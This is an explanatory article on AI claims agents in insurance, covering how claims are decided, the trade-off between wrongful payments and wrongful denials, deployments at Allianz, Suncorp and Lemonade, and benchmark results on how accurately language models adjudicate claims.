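# AI Agents Deciding Insurance Claims When Policyholders Act Strategically

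## How insurance claims are decided and what each side wants

An insurance policy is a promise to pay for certain losses, and a claim is the policyholder's request for that payment. Deciding whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes is called adjudication. For most of the industry's history, people did nearly all of this work, including adjusters in property and motor insurance, and claims examiners, nurses and doctors in health insurance. Decades ago, software took over the parts that a fixed rule can settle. Insurers have now begun to try claims agents, which are AI systems built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which reads and writes ordinary text). A claims agent uses tools to read the file, query records, and propose or make a payment. Both the claimant and the insurer that runs the agent stand to gain or lose money depending on what it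 concludes.

### A burst pipe, from notice to appeal

Suppose a homeowner with an ordinary American homeowner's policy comes back from a week away in January and finds water running through the kitchen ceiling from a burst pipe under the upstairs bathroom. The claim would go roughly like this.

The homeowner reports the damage by phone, app or web form. Insurers call this report the first notice of loss, and it usually contains a date, an address, some photographs and a description in the homeowner's own words. The insurer then checks whether the policy was in force that day, whether the homeowner had paid the premium, and whether the policy insures this house against this kind of damage. Most of these checks only require looking things up.

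The cause of a loss is harder to establish. Homeowner's policies generally cover water that escapes suddenly and by accident but not water from a joint that has seeped for months, and both leave a wet ceiling. To tell them apart, an adjuster looks at the pipe, the staining and the plumber's note. The cause also determines which exclusions (clauses that remove certain losses from cover) matter. Many policies exclude frozen pipes in an empty house unless the owner took reasonable care to keep the heating on, so the whole claim can depend on how the thermostat was set a week ago. In American courts, the policyholder generally has to show that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies.

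The insurer next works out how much to pay. Suppose a contractor estimates $18,000 for a new ceiling, floor and cabinets. The insurer subtracts $4,000 for age and wear and $1,000 for the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, and pays $13,000. If the policy promises replacement cost, the insurer pays the other $4,000 once the repairs are done. The two sides can dispute all these figures except the deductible.

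The insurer may pay in full, pay in part or deny the claim. A homeowner who disagrees can ask the insurer to reconsider, complain to the state insurance regulator, or sue. Health insurance has a more formal process, with an appeal to the insurer and then, for many denials, a review by an independent reviewer. Health insurers also make many decisions before there is a bill, through prior authorization, the approval that a doctor must get before giving certain treatments.

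### The two errors

An insurer makes a wrongful payment when it pays money it does not owe on a claim, and a wrongful denial when it refuses to pay money it does owe. Either error can affect a whole claim or part of one. The insurer can make both errors on one burst-pipe claim if it pays for floorboards that had rotted years earlier and refuses to pay for cabinets that the water ruined.

Wrongful payments and wrongful denials harm different people. The insurer bears a wrongful payment first and, if such payments are common, recovers the money from all its policyholders through higher premiums. Spread across them, $5,000 adds very little to each premium. A wrongful denial of $5,000 falls on one household, when it already has a damaged home to repair. In health insurance, the patient may go without treatment, and a later payment can't undo the harm.

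Wrongful payments and wrongful denials are both hard to count. The person best placed to report a wrongful payment is the one who received it, who has little reason to do so. A wrongful denial comes to light mainly when the claimant contests it, so it usually goes unrecorded if the claimant gives up. The usual measure is the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer or an outside reviewer reverses. Because it covers only appealed denials, it is not the error rate for all denials.

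An insurer working from the same evidence can pay fewer bad claims only by refusing more valid ones, and vice versa. If it requires a plumber's report for every leak, it will stop some bad claims but also refuse some valid ones from people who threw the pipe away. It can reduce both errors only by learning more about the loss, which costs money.

### What each side stands to gain

The homeowner knows whether the heating was on, how long the stain had been there and whether the cabinets were already warped. The insurer can find these things out through an audit, a check that takes money or time, such as an inspection or a request for original receipts. It cannot sensibly send an inspector to every small claim. A strategic policyholder chooses what to report, and how, based on what they expect the insurer to check and pay. They might invent a loss, or pad a real one by listing a coffee machine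 that was never in the kitchen or asking the contractor to add $1,000 to the estimate to cover the deductible. Padding is harder to catch because the loss and most of the paperwork are real.

Honest claimants also have to choose their words, and some choose words that hurt their claims. For example, a homeowner whose pipe burst might call it a "leak," which describes a loss the policy excludes.

Other people also have a stake in what a claim says. The repair company writes the estimate and earns more from a larger job. A doctor's notes and billing codes often decide a health claim, and the doctor's income depends on them. A law firm paid a share of the recovery earns more when the recovery is larger. All of them can inflate a claim. They also know what evidence an insurer needs, so a claimant with a good contractor or lawyer is less likely to miss out on money the insurer owes.

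An insurer collects premiums before any loss occurs, so it keeps whatever it does not pay out and earns interest while it delays payment. On small claims, it may still prefer to pay without investigating, because investigating costs more than paying the exaggerated amount. In the United States, federal law requires health insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on care and quality improvement or refund the difference, and many large employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them. In both cases, the saving from a denial goes partly or wholly to someone other than the insurer.

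Reputation restrains an insurer somewhat, although most customers learn how it handles claims only when they make one. State regulators examine claims practices and can impose fines. Under the American legal doctrine of bad faith, an insurer that unreasonably refuses or delays a claim can owe damages beyond the amount of the claim.

A little arithmetic shows why the extra damages matter. Let *C* be the value of a valid claim and *p* the share of wrongly refused claimants who fight on and win. If losing costs the insurer only the claim, refusal costs it *pC* on average and payment costs it *C*, so refusal is cheaper whenever *p* is below one. Now add bad-faith damages *D* for each claimant who wins. Refusal costs *p*(*C* + *D*), and payment becomes the cheaper course only when

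*D* > *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If one refused claimant in ten wins and the claim is worth $10,000, *D* has to exceed $90,000. Legal costs, fines and lost customers all lower that figure. But in many states an insurer is not liable for bad faith if it had a fairly debatable reason for refusing, even a wrong one. And most private-sector employees who have health cover through work cannot bring a bad-faith claim, because the federal statute on employee benefits displaces it.

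### What makes a system a claims agent

Insurers have used the term AI for several different things. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators set common standards, had to define the term when it surveyed motor and home insurers. It defined AI or machine learning as an automated process that starts to recognise patterns without being programmed to reach a set result, whereas an ordinary algorithm follows predetermined rules (Carrier Management, 2024).

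A rule engine is ordinary software under that distinction. It might pay the burst-pipe claim at once if the policy is active, the cause code is "water, sudden" and the amount is under $1,000. A scoring model trained on past claims returns a number, such as a 12 percent chance of fraud, which the insurer uses to decide who looks at the file. A claims agent could read the homeowner's description, open the policy, find the clause about frozen pipes, look up the temperature that week, request the plumber's invoice, compare it with the photographs and then pay $13,000.

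Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, presented a similar division to NAIC's working group on AI in August 2026. The minutes (NAIC, 2026) record three categories: predictive AI, which scores or flags; generative AI, which summarises and drafts, and can sound confident when it is wrong; and agentic AI, which works through steps towards a goal and can change things along the way. In an agentic system, one error can cause others and spread through the workflow before a person can step in. Imsirovic set the strictest demands for systems that combine autonomy with serious consequences, and gave routing and paying claims as an example.

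Some current tools help process claims, but people still make the decisions. The reinsurer Swiss Re has one called ClaimsGenAI for its corporate claims, which number more than 40,000 a year. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, the tool sorts and scans the documents when a first notice of loss arrives, and it raised over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in its first year.

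Reading free text matters because the claimant writes it. On a form with a dozen fields, the homeowner controls only a dozen answers, and the insurer can check the important ones. Older models used some text, but *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reduced each narrative to keywords, topic labels or a string of numbers before feeding it to a conventional statistical model. This discarded most of the context. Mo and colleagues consider this a defect because the true cause of a loss often appears only in the narrative. Discarding context probably also gave insurers some protection, because a claimant could try to include the right keyword, but a plausible explanation for missing receipts had little effect on the model.

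Their own system takes the customer's complaint and the stated cause of a fault in a product under warranty, and writes out the corrective action. They trained it on past claims from one company, and in about 80 percent of the cases they evaluated, its answer was nearly identical to the recorded action. This figure measures agreement with the company's past decisions, including its mistakes. The model also helps an adjuster rather than paying claims itself. Still, like a claims agent, it relies partly on the customer's own account of the problem. The tone, order, emphasis and omissions of that account can all affect the result, as can a sentence addressed to the system.

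When an agent can also act, that influence can lead to payments. Imsirovic cited work by the Bank of England and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They examined more than 177,000 tools that developers in all industries had built for AI agents over 16 months. In that time, tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65 percent. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in one year.

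Three of the best-documented disputes about automated claims concern nH Predict, PxDx and MiDAS. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. Cigna's PxDx compared the code for a procedure with a list of diagnoses. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used MiDAS to flag claimants for fraud. None of these systems was a language-model agent, and a well-written letter could not have persuaded any of them. But in each case, an organisation with an interest in the result had to decide how much to rely on the system's output and how closely a person should check it. An organisation that uses a claims agent has to make the same decisions.

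American regulators have taken much the same view. When NAIC's working group was designing a questionnaire on insurers' AI, the life insurers' trade association asked it to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. The group refused because such systems still influence the people who decide, according to the December 2025 minutes (NAIC, 2026).

### How many insurers use AI in claims

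The most widely quoted American figures on insurers' use of AI come from four NAIC surveys, collected in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They count insurers that use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it anywhere in the business, so they are well above actual use in claims. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, notes that the health and life surveys included generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that many people would not call AI, while the motor and home surveys left them out.

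| Line of insurance | Date of report | Insurers answering | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI | Counts generalized linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The motor report came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so its 88 percent figure has almost nothing to do with language models. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI* reported that 54 percent of home insurers were using AI for claims and 42 percent for fraud detection.

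Health insurance has the newest and most detailed numbers. NAIC (2025) found that 84 percent of health insurers were already using AI, based on answers given between November 2024 and January 2025. Humphreys lists claims adjudication as 62 percent "in production", which could mean the share of insurers with a working model or the share of models past testing. The counts by task are clearer. Of the 76 companies selling individual medical plans, 20 were using, planning or exploring AI to determine whether a patient was eligible for a benefit, and 27 to analyse the coding of medical claims. For prior authorization, 52 reported AI for approving requests and only 9 for denying them.

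That last gap offers some reassurance about wrongful denial, but less than it seems to. If software approves the easy requests, the person who reviews the rest knows that the software did not approve them and may judge them with that in mind.

More recent surveys are broader. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reported in October that two-thirds of the insurers and brokers in a Moody's study had AI in production across core operations, while most did not consistently track the returns. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, mostly in trials and mostly for internal work such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports.

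Agents are a small part of insurers' use of AI. Of the 957 uses of generative AI that the European insurers listed, 84 were agentic, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), and most of those were at an early stage. The insurers expected wider use in claims within three to five years. Imsirovic told the American regulators in August 2026 that operational and regulatory worries were holding back agentic AI, which was still mostly in early pilots, and that most of the deployments he saw were in low-stakes roles such as answering common questions. Allianz, Suncorp and Lemonade have gone further. The NAIC surveys do not show how many other insurers have, because they did not count agents separately. The draft questionnaire that twelve states were testing in 2026 will not show this either. Although it has a row for claims and adjudication, insurers count generative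 and agentic models together in a single column.

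## Claims agents in use at Allianz, Suncorp and Lemonade

Allianz, a German insurer active in almost 70 countries, tried its first claims agents on claims for spoiled food. When a storm cuts the power in Australia, many people lose the food in their refrigerators, which standard contents insurance typically covers. These claims are simple, but they arrive when staff are busy with claims for flooded houses and damaged roofs, so a food claim could take four days or more, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025).

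Food claims are a sensible place to start because a payment finishes them, whereas most storm damage also needs a builder. The *FY26 Annual Report* (2026) of Suncorp, a large insurer in Australia and New Zealand, puts the life of a natural hazard claim at 108 days, up from 74 the year before. The increase came from longer repairs, which an agent can't shorten by reading files faster.

### Project Nemo, step by step

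Allianz launched Project Nemo, its system for spoiled food claims, in Australia in July 2025. It has seven agents, each with one task. Allianz explains them using an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses food worth 250 Australian dollars (AUD) in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide and files a claim online.

A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoiled in severe weather. The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner. Finally, the audit agent reviews the process and summarizes the other agents' decisions for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay.

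All this takes less than five minutes, from when Laura files until the staff member's review. Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80 percent, and that claims under AUD 500 now take a day or a few hours. Most of that time is probably spent waiting for a person and making the payment. An insurer that wanted to settle claims even faster would be tempted to let the agents pay them.

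The coverage and weather checks do not depend much on what Laura writes, since Allianz holds the policy and can look up the weather. But neither check shows how much food she lost. There could have been a storm over Adelaide without a power cut in her street, or a power cut when her refrigerator was not full. Laura could claim AUD 400 for AUD 250 of food and pass both checks. The fraud and payout agents have to catch that kind of padding, and Allianz does not explain what evidence they use.

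### Who takes the decision at Allianz

Allianz has described the last step in two ways. In the November 2025 account, a person decides every payment, and Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says that "payout decisions are never automated". Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* repeats the point. In *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, Allianz says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers but does not mention who approves the rest.

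Both accounts could be accurate if a person still approves every claim and passes the doubtful ones to a more experienced colleague. Allianz may instead have begun to let Nemo pay claims itself between November and March. The later wording fits this second explanation slightly better, because there is less need to escalate rejections if a person already decides every claim, but Allianz does not announce such a change in that account. The two accounts also use different baselines. In the later one, the time taken on claims under AUD 500 falls from around seven days to less than one, which would be a cut of more than 85 percent, and 95 percent of food claims are for AUD 500 or less.

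In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7 percent of its pet insurance claims in Germany fully automatically, and customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours. Customers or their agents upload an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. Allianz's privacy notices explain when it may handle a claim without human involvement, and customers can always reach a person.

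About half of one product's claims went through without a person reviewing them in the same year that Janssen called a "human in the loop" a core principle of all Allianz's AI applications. The phrase is loose enough to cover both systems. For Nemo, in the November account, it means that a person approves each payment. The March account defines it as designated people who monitor the system and can step in or correct its results. Under the March definition, an invoice that went straight through had human oversight even though nobody looked at it.

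Allianz is also considering agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage assessments, where the sums are larger and the facts are harder to look up than weather data.

### Suncorp's five agents

Suncorp has set its agents a harder task. Wright's *Suncorp leans on AI to reshape insurance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company's chief executive, Steve Johnston, told investors that its agentic programme was in full-scale delivery, with the first uses in claims and customer service on track. Cyber Daily's *Suncorp trials agentic AI in insurance claims processing* (2026) reported on 22 June that the agents could start work as early as that month. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* gives the details, from a conference talk by Kranthi Nekkalapu, an executive in Suncorp's AI practice.

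Nekkalapu said that about five agents would take over parts of the process. In Suncorp's reference design, agents record and validate the first report, classify it and send it to the right team, check the cover, send out a repairer and calculate the settlement. Voice agents were already taking some first reports and passing the complex ones to people.

Checking cover is the difficult part. In Nekkalapu's example, a tree falls on a retaining wall in a storm and damages a pipe, and water from the pipe seeps into a garage and ruins the carpets. Cover depends on whether the storm, the impact of the tree or the leaking water caused the loss. Nekkalapu said Suncorp had built a workflow that works this out with 99 percent accuracy. iTnews does not report how Suncorp measured the accuracy, or whether the errors were wrongful payments or wrongful denials.

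Suncorp monitors its agents through traces, which are step-by-step records of their actions. Every agent and workflow sends its traces to one central system in real time. Business staff can use the traces to see why the system reached a decision on a claim, and engineers can use them to find the step that went wrong. Suncorp also has a library of about 100 controls for different kinds of AI application and risk, and its safety team uses the traces to check whether the controls work. Nekkalapu said the things the company has to watch for include attacks on the agents by outsiders.

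Suncorp also wants what Nekkalapu called a "human gate" for refusals. He described the plan tentatively, saying rejected claims "may have to go through a mandatory human review".

It is unclear whether the five agents went live on schedule. Suncorp's annual report, published on 12 August 2026, counts more than 20 generative AI projects launched during the year and describes four of them. One helps home claims staff interpret the policy document, cutting the time this takes by about 25 percent. Another has summarised more than 130,000 claim documents, and a third picks out complaints in customers' emails. None of these decides a claim. S&P Global's *Australia's general insurers scale up AI as regulators urge risk management* (2026), published on 1 September, does not confirm the launch either. It reports that Suncorp was expanding AI in claims and that its recent deployments had mainly served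 productivity.

The fourth tool in the annual report reviews the customer's description of the accident when they lodge a motor claim online. Suncorp says it improved the quality of those descriptions by 85 percent, but does not define quality. If the tool works by asking for missing details, it should help honest drivers who would otherwise leave out something that supports their claim, but it would also show dishonest drivers which details the insurer expects.

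### What Lemonade's costs reveal

Lemonade sells renters, home, car and pet insurance in the United States and Europe, and advertises instant claims processing. It had about 3.5 million customers in the third quarter of 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*). The quarterly highlights on its investor website do not give the share of claims it settles without a person, but they include some information about cost, which is an indirect guide to how much of the work software does.

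The usual measure of claims-handling cost is the loss adjustment expense ratio, which Insurance Journal (2025) defines as the cost of handling claims divided by gross earned premium (the premium for cover already provided, before the insurer pays for reinsurance). Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* reported that Lemonade's ratio fell from 13 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the number of claims grew more than two and a half times. Larger insurers typically have a ratio of around 9 percent. Lemonade (2026) reported a record low of 5 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

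A falling ratio can simply mean that premiums rose, so it helps to look at the cost in dollars. Lemonade's annualised premiums grew from $609 million in late 2022 to about $1.16 billion three years later, while the ratio fell from 13 percent to 7 percent, so the cost stayed at roughly $80 million a year. Lemonade handled over two and a half times as many claims for about the same money, and the average cost per claim fell by around 60 percent. A shift towards pet insurance, where claims are frequent and small, could explain part of that drop, but the cost fell within pet insurance too. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts the cost of handling a pet claim at $44 in 2021 and $14 in 2025, and credits AI for much of the improvement.

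Fourteen dollars per claim pays for little checking. If calling a vet and comparing the records with the invoice cost $70 in staff time, Lemonade could do this for only one pet claim in five, and would have nothing left to spend on the other four.

Cheap claims handling would not be worthwhile if it let through many false claims, and some of the resulting losses should show up in the loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims. Lemonade's loss ratio fell from 73 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2025. In pet insurance it rose by one point, to 70 percent, while the handling cost per claim fell from $19 to $14. These figures make a large number of wrongful payments unlikely. They cannot rule out a smaller, steady number, because Lemonade also changed its prices and declined to renew some policies, and wrongful denials would also lower the ratio.

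In November 2026, Lemonade announced that support for customers' "personal AI agents" was coming soon. If these agents can file claims, software will write the account of the loss as well as read it.

### Machines may pay but not deny

Allianz and Suncorp have moved towards the same rule, under which software may approve a claim but a person must confirm a refusal, though neither follows it in every detail. In Allianz's first account of Nemo, a person also approves payments. Allianz does not say whether the German pet claims it processes automatically include refusals. Suncorp described its human check before the agents were in use. Lemonade's cost figures do not show who decides its refusals.

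The rule uses human review to guard against wrongful denials, which leave a single household to bear the loss. An agent cannot refuse a valid claim on its own because it misread an exclusion or mistook an unusual phrase for a sign of fraud. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes, and a claims handler who sees the same odd refusal ten times in a morning may notice the pattern.

The rule also affects the insurer's incentives. Each refusal takes staff time, while an automatic payment takes almost none. An insurer that follows the rule cannot save money by having software refuse thousands of claims at no cost, but it can still save money if its staff confirm refusals without really reading them.

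Human review of rejected claims may miss partial payments. Suppose Laura claims AUD 400 and the payout agent pays her AUD 250. If she was owed the full amount, the agent has wrongly denied part of her claim, but the system may have recorded an approval. Allianz refers to "potential rejections" and Suncorp to "rejected claims", and neither explains whether a reduced payment counts. If it doesn't, an agent could underpay every claim without a person seeing any of them. Repeated requests for more documents could have a similar effect if claimants give up before the agent rejects their claims.

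Because the rule sends claims that look doubtful to people, a dishonest claimant does best to file one that looks routine, such as a small claim for damage from a real storm under a policy that plainly covers it. The claimant then has to deceive only the software. If the money arrives within hours, they learn that the story worked and can reuse it or pass it on. A human adjuster might become suspicious on seeing a fifth claim for an identical refrigerator, but an agent that judges each claim separately will not detect the repetition unless the insurer has built a check across claims.

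A limit such as AUD 500 caps the loss on each claim but not the total. If 10,000 people claim for food after a cyclone and one in five adds AUD 100, the insurer overpays by AUD 200,000. If a proper check costs AUD 30, checking every claim costs AUD 300,000, so accepting the padding is cheaper. That can be reasonable, and honest claimants benefit from the speed. It becomes less reasonable if more people learn that nobody checks, or if the insurer handles AUD 5,000 car repairs the same way.

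The monitoring the insurers describe is better suited to finding problems other than false claims. Allianz's dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. Where a person decides, they can show how often staff disagree with the agents. Where software pays alone, its output is the outcome, so there is nothing to compare it with. Suncorp's traces could show that an agent approved a claim for spoiled food because the weather matched the claim and the amount was low. Every step could be correct even if the refrigerator had been empty.

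To find out how often that happens, an insurer would have to properly investigate a random sample of automatically paid claims and a random sample of refusals. Allianz, Suncorp and Lemonade supplied nearly all the figures on their systems, and the trade press mostly repeated them. The figures cover speed, cost and volume, along with Suncorp's unexplained 99 percent, but none is a rate of wrongful payments or denials.

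## How accurately language models decide claims

Measuring how often a claims agent is wrong requires knowing the right answer to each claim, but there is usually no agreed list of right answers for real claims. Researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University therefore built *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers) of 3,780 invented claims in motor, property and health insurance. They calculated the correct payment for each claim from fixed rules and compared it with the answers of six language models.

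### How the researchers built the claims

Claims experts, with help from language models, broke policy terms, insurance law and their own knowledge into small rules that are each true or false for a given claim. A disclosure clause, for instance, becomes several questions: whether the customer told the truth when buying the policy, whether any omission was deliberate or grossly negligent, whether it affected the insurer's decision to offer cover, and whether the insurer already knew. The average claim involves about 23 rules, for a total of 86,656 rule judgments. Property claims have 28 rules each, motor claims about 25, medical claims 17 and critical illness claims 14.

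The rules feed into three modules. "Contract and claim eligibility" checks whether the policy was in force and this person may claim. "Event and causation" determines what happened and why. "Coverage and exclusions" determines whether the policy covers that kind of loss. For the homeowner with the burst pipe, the modules would check the premium record, whether the pipe broke suddenly or leaked slowly, and the clause about frozen pipes.

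GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, then wrote claim files containing evidence for each rule. The researchers started with 375 claims and added about nine variants of each. Each variant changes the facts behind one rule to flip that rule's answer, and leaves unrelated evidence unchanged. An original claim and its variants form a family. Because claims within a family are so similar, the benchmark's 3,780 claims provide less independent evidence than 3,780 unrelated claims would.

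GPT-5.6-Sol was also one of the six models tested, so it might have found its own writing easier to judge. The researchers checked this by having a DeepSeek model write the claims instead. No model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.09 percentage points.

### A hospital bill, worked through

The researchers published the full logic for one simplified medical policy. The insurer pays only if all three modules come out true. The event and causation module has this form:

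*covered medical event* AND *expenses related and necessary* AND (*outside the waiting period* OR *accident exception* OR *waiver*)

A waiting period is the time at the start of a policy when certain claims are not payable. In the example, the patient's treatment falls inside it, but the module is still true because an accident caused the treatment and the exception applies. The coverage module is easy to get wrong in a similar way. An exclusion blocks payment only if the facts it describes are present, those facts are connected to the loss, the clause is legally effective, and no exception restores the cover. Here the first three conditions hold, but an exception restores the cover, so the exclusion does not block payment.

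The insurer therefore owes something, and has to work out how much. The bill is 24,000 yuan. The policy does not cover 2,000 of that, and other compensation accounts for another 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest:

0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan.

If only 6,500 yuan remains under the policy limit, the insurer pays 6,500.

Mistakes on this claim affect the payout very differently. A model that misses the accident exception refuses a valid claim. A model that leaves out the other compensation pays 17,000 yuan instead of 7,000. But a model that wrongly places the treatment outside the waiting period still pays the correct 7,000 yuan, because the accident exception leads to the same result.

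### Six models and four claims experts

The researchers put the questions to each model in separate requests. For each rule, the model received the claim file and the text of that rule. For the modules and the payout decision, it received the file without the rule texts or its own earlier answers. If it decided to pay, the researchers asked for the amount in another request. The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows how often a model would get every rule right if its errors were independent, a calculation explained below.

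| Model | Payout decision | Decision and amount | Single rules | All rules of a claim | All rules, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05 | 69.72 | 95.48 | 36.90 | 35 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29 | 73.15 | 94.58 | 31.96 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64 | 64.88 | 91.85 | 26.43 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23 | 47.54 | 91.48 | 15.03 | 13 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19 | 64.26 | 89.31 | 14.68 | 7 |
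| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46 | 69.21 | 87.13 | 26.51 | 4 |

Even the best model got about one payout decision in five wrong. The researchers did not separate wrongful payments from wrongful denials, so it's unclear whether most of the errors would hurt insurers or claimants.

The models rank differently when they must also get the amount right. Kimi-K2.6 ranks first on payout decisions, by about five claims, but fifth when the amount must be correct to within one yuan or 0.01 percent. Checking the amount is this test's main advantage over InsLogicBench, which Jin Liu and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026. InsLogicBench tests whether a model can use the facts of a case and the policy clauses to reason to a verdict. A test that stops at the verdict would count paying 1,000 yuan on a 7,000 yuan claim as correct.

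Four claims experts judged about a tenth of the families without seeing the reference answers. They got 96.79 percent of payout decisions and 96.32 percent of amounts right. Their accuracy on decisions was about 17 points higher than the best model's, but the comparison slightly favors the experts because they had the rules and the calculation method, while the models made their payout decisions without the rule texts. An insurer could easily give a model the rules at that stage, which might close part of the gap.

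All six models were least accurate on the causation module, scoring between 70 and 76 percent, whereas experts scored 97.61 percent, their best result on any module. GPT-5.6-Sol scored over 91 percent on each of the other two modules. Suncorp's figure of 99 percent may be right for a workflow built around causation, but a general model given a claim file is much less accurate.

Every model had its lowest payout accuracy on medical claims, at 65 to 74 percent, although these involve fewer rules than motor or property claims. The difficulty of a claim therefore does not depend only on the number of rules. Kimi-K2.6 got 87 percent of motor decisions right but only 70 percent of medical ones, so an insurer that tested it only on motor claims would learn little about how well it decides medical claims.

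### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48 percent of single rules correctly, yet it got all the rules right in only 36.90 percent of claims. Most of this drop is simple multiplication. If a model has a 0.9548 chance of getting each rule right, and a claim has 23 rules, the chance of getting them all right is

0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35.

Getting all 23 right in 90 percent of claims would take about 99.5 percent accuracy on each rule.

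The calculation assumes that every rule is equally hard and that one mistake in a file makes another no more likely. These assumptions don't hold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If they did, it would have got all the rules right in 4 percent of claims, but it did so in 26.51 percent because its errors were concentrated in certain claims. It made about three rule errors per claim on average, but roughly a quarter of claims had none, so the others averaged about four. One property rule, P01, accounts for some of this, since the model misjudged it in 77 percent of cases. A model that misreads the cause of a loss will probably also get several related rules wrong.

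The close match for GPT-5.6-Sol is partly luck. It also had a weak spot, a property rule on whether an expense falls under an exclusion. It got this rule wrong 44 percent of the time, nearly ten times its average error rate. Weak spots like this lower the share of flawless claims, while clumping of errors raises it, and for GPT-5.6-Sol the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

If the published figures are correct, the experts' errors were far more concentrated in particular claims than any model's. The experts judged 93.99 percent of single rules correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol, but got every rule right in 92.46 percent of claims. For both figures to be true, they must have got most of the rules wrong in about one claim in thirteen and made no mistakes in the rest. They may have misunderstood those claims as a whole, or the table may contain a mistake.

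Errors are easier for an insurer to deal with when they are concentrated in a few rules. If the insurer discovers that a model fails on P01, it can rewrite the instruction or send every claim that depends on P01 to a person. It has no comparable fix when errors are spread thinly over all the rules.

### Right decisions with wrong judgments behind them

GPT-5.6-Sol reached the right payout decision but got at least one rule wrong in 48.20 percent of all claims, or 60 percent of the claims it decided correctly. For Kimi-K2.6, the share of correctly decided claims with at least one wrong rule was 84 percent.

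A mistake about one rule often doesn't change the decision, as with the waiting period in the medical example. This is especially true of refusals, because one failed condition is enough to refuse a claim. If a policy had lapsed and the loss also fell under an exclusion, a model that notices the lapse but overlooks the exclusion still correctly refuses the claim.

Another reason is that the models applied the rules and decided the payout in separate requests. A model made its payout decision afresh from the file, so an error on a rule did not carry over. Accuracy on the rules and accuracy on the payout were only loosely connected. GPT-5.6-Sol's payout decision was correct 86 percent of the time when it had every rule right and 76 percent when it had at least one wrong. In 5.05 percent of all claims, it got every rule right but the payout decision wrong.

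Those last cases suggest having ordinary software combine the rule judgments, which would eliminate that kind of error. But any wrong judgment on a rule that decides the claim would then produce a wrong decision. If the model missed an accident exception, for example, the software would always refuse the claim, whereas a model reading the whole file might still correctly approve it. The researchers did not compare the two designs.

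Studies of reasoning in other fields have also found that models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' final answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, but in its own tests, the gap was smaller for the largest and best models. InsClaimBench loosely fits that pattern. The two models that judged rules best also made rule errors in the smallest share of their right decisions, though that share was still high, at 60 percent.

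GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged the rule on excluded expenses about as often when its payout decision was right as it did overall. An insurer that checks only whether the agent paid the right claims will miss these errors. They matter when the agent also has to write the reasons for a refusal, and when the next claim depends on the rule it keeps getting wrong.

### When one fact changes

The variants test whether a model treats two nearly identical claims differently for the right reason. For example, two homeowners may claim for the same kind of burst pipe, but one left the heating on and the other turned it off. That difference may affect their cover but should not affect their premium records.

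Models handled the change better for single rules than for modules. GPT-5.6-Sol was right on both versions 84 percent of the time when a rule's answer flipped, but only 68 percent of the time when a module's answer flipped. Across the six models, 29 to 40 percent of required module changes failed even though the model had judged the original correctly.

Even when a model judged all the changed rules correctly and calculated the original payment correctly, it also got the variant's payment wrong in 9 to 19 percent of such pairs. These errors occurred both when the payment should have changed and when it should have stayed the same.

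The researchers also looked at pairs in which a module's answer flips but the correct payment does not. Under the logic of the medical example, any failed module blocks payment, so the correct payment in these pairs must be zero both times, with something else blocking it in the version where the module passes. When a model correctly refused payment in both versions, it still misjudged the module that changed in 27 to 68 percent of pairs, depending on the model. These percentages are rough because there were only 111 to 147 such pairs per model, but models clearly made many correct refusals while misjudging part of the claim.

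The researchers describe these results as a failure to pass changes along the chain of decisions. That wording can mislead, because the models never saw a change. They judged each file from scratch, so the results show inconsistency between similar claimants. Finding out whether an agent notices a change partway through its work would require a different kind of test.

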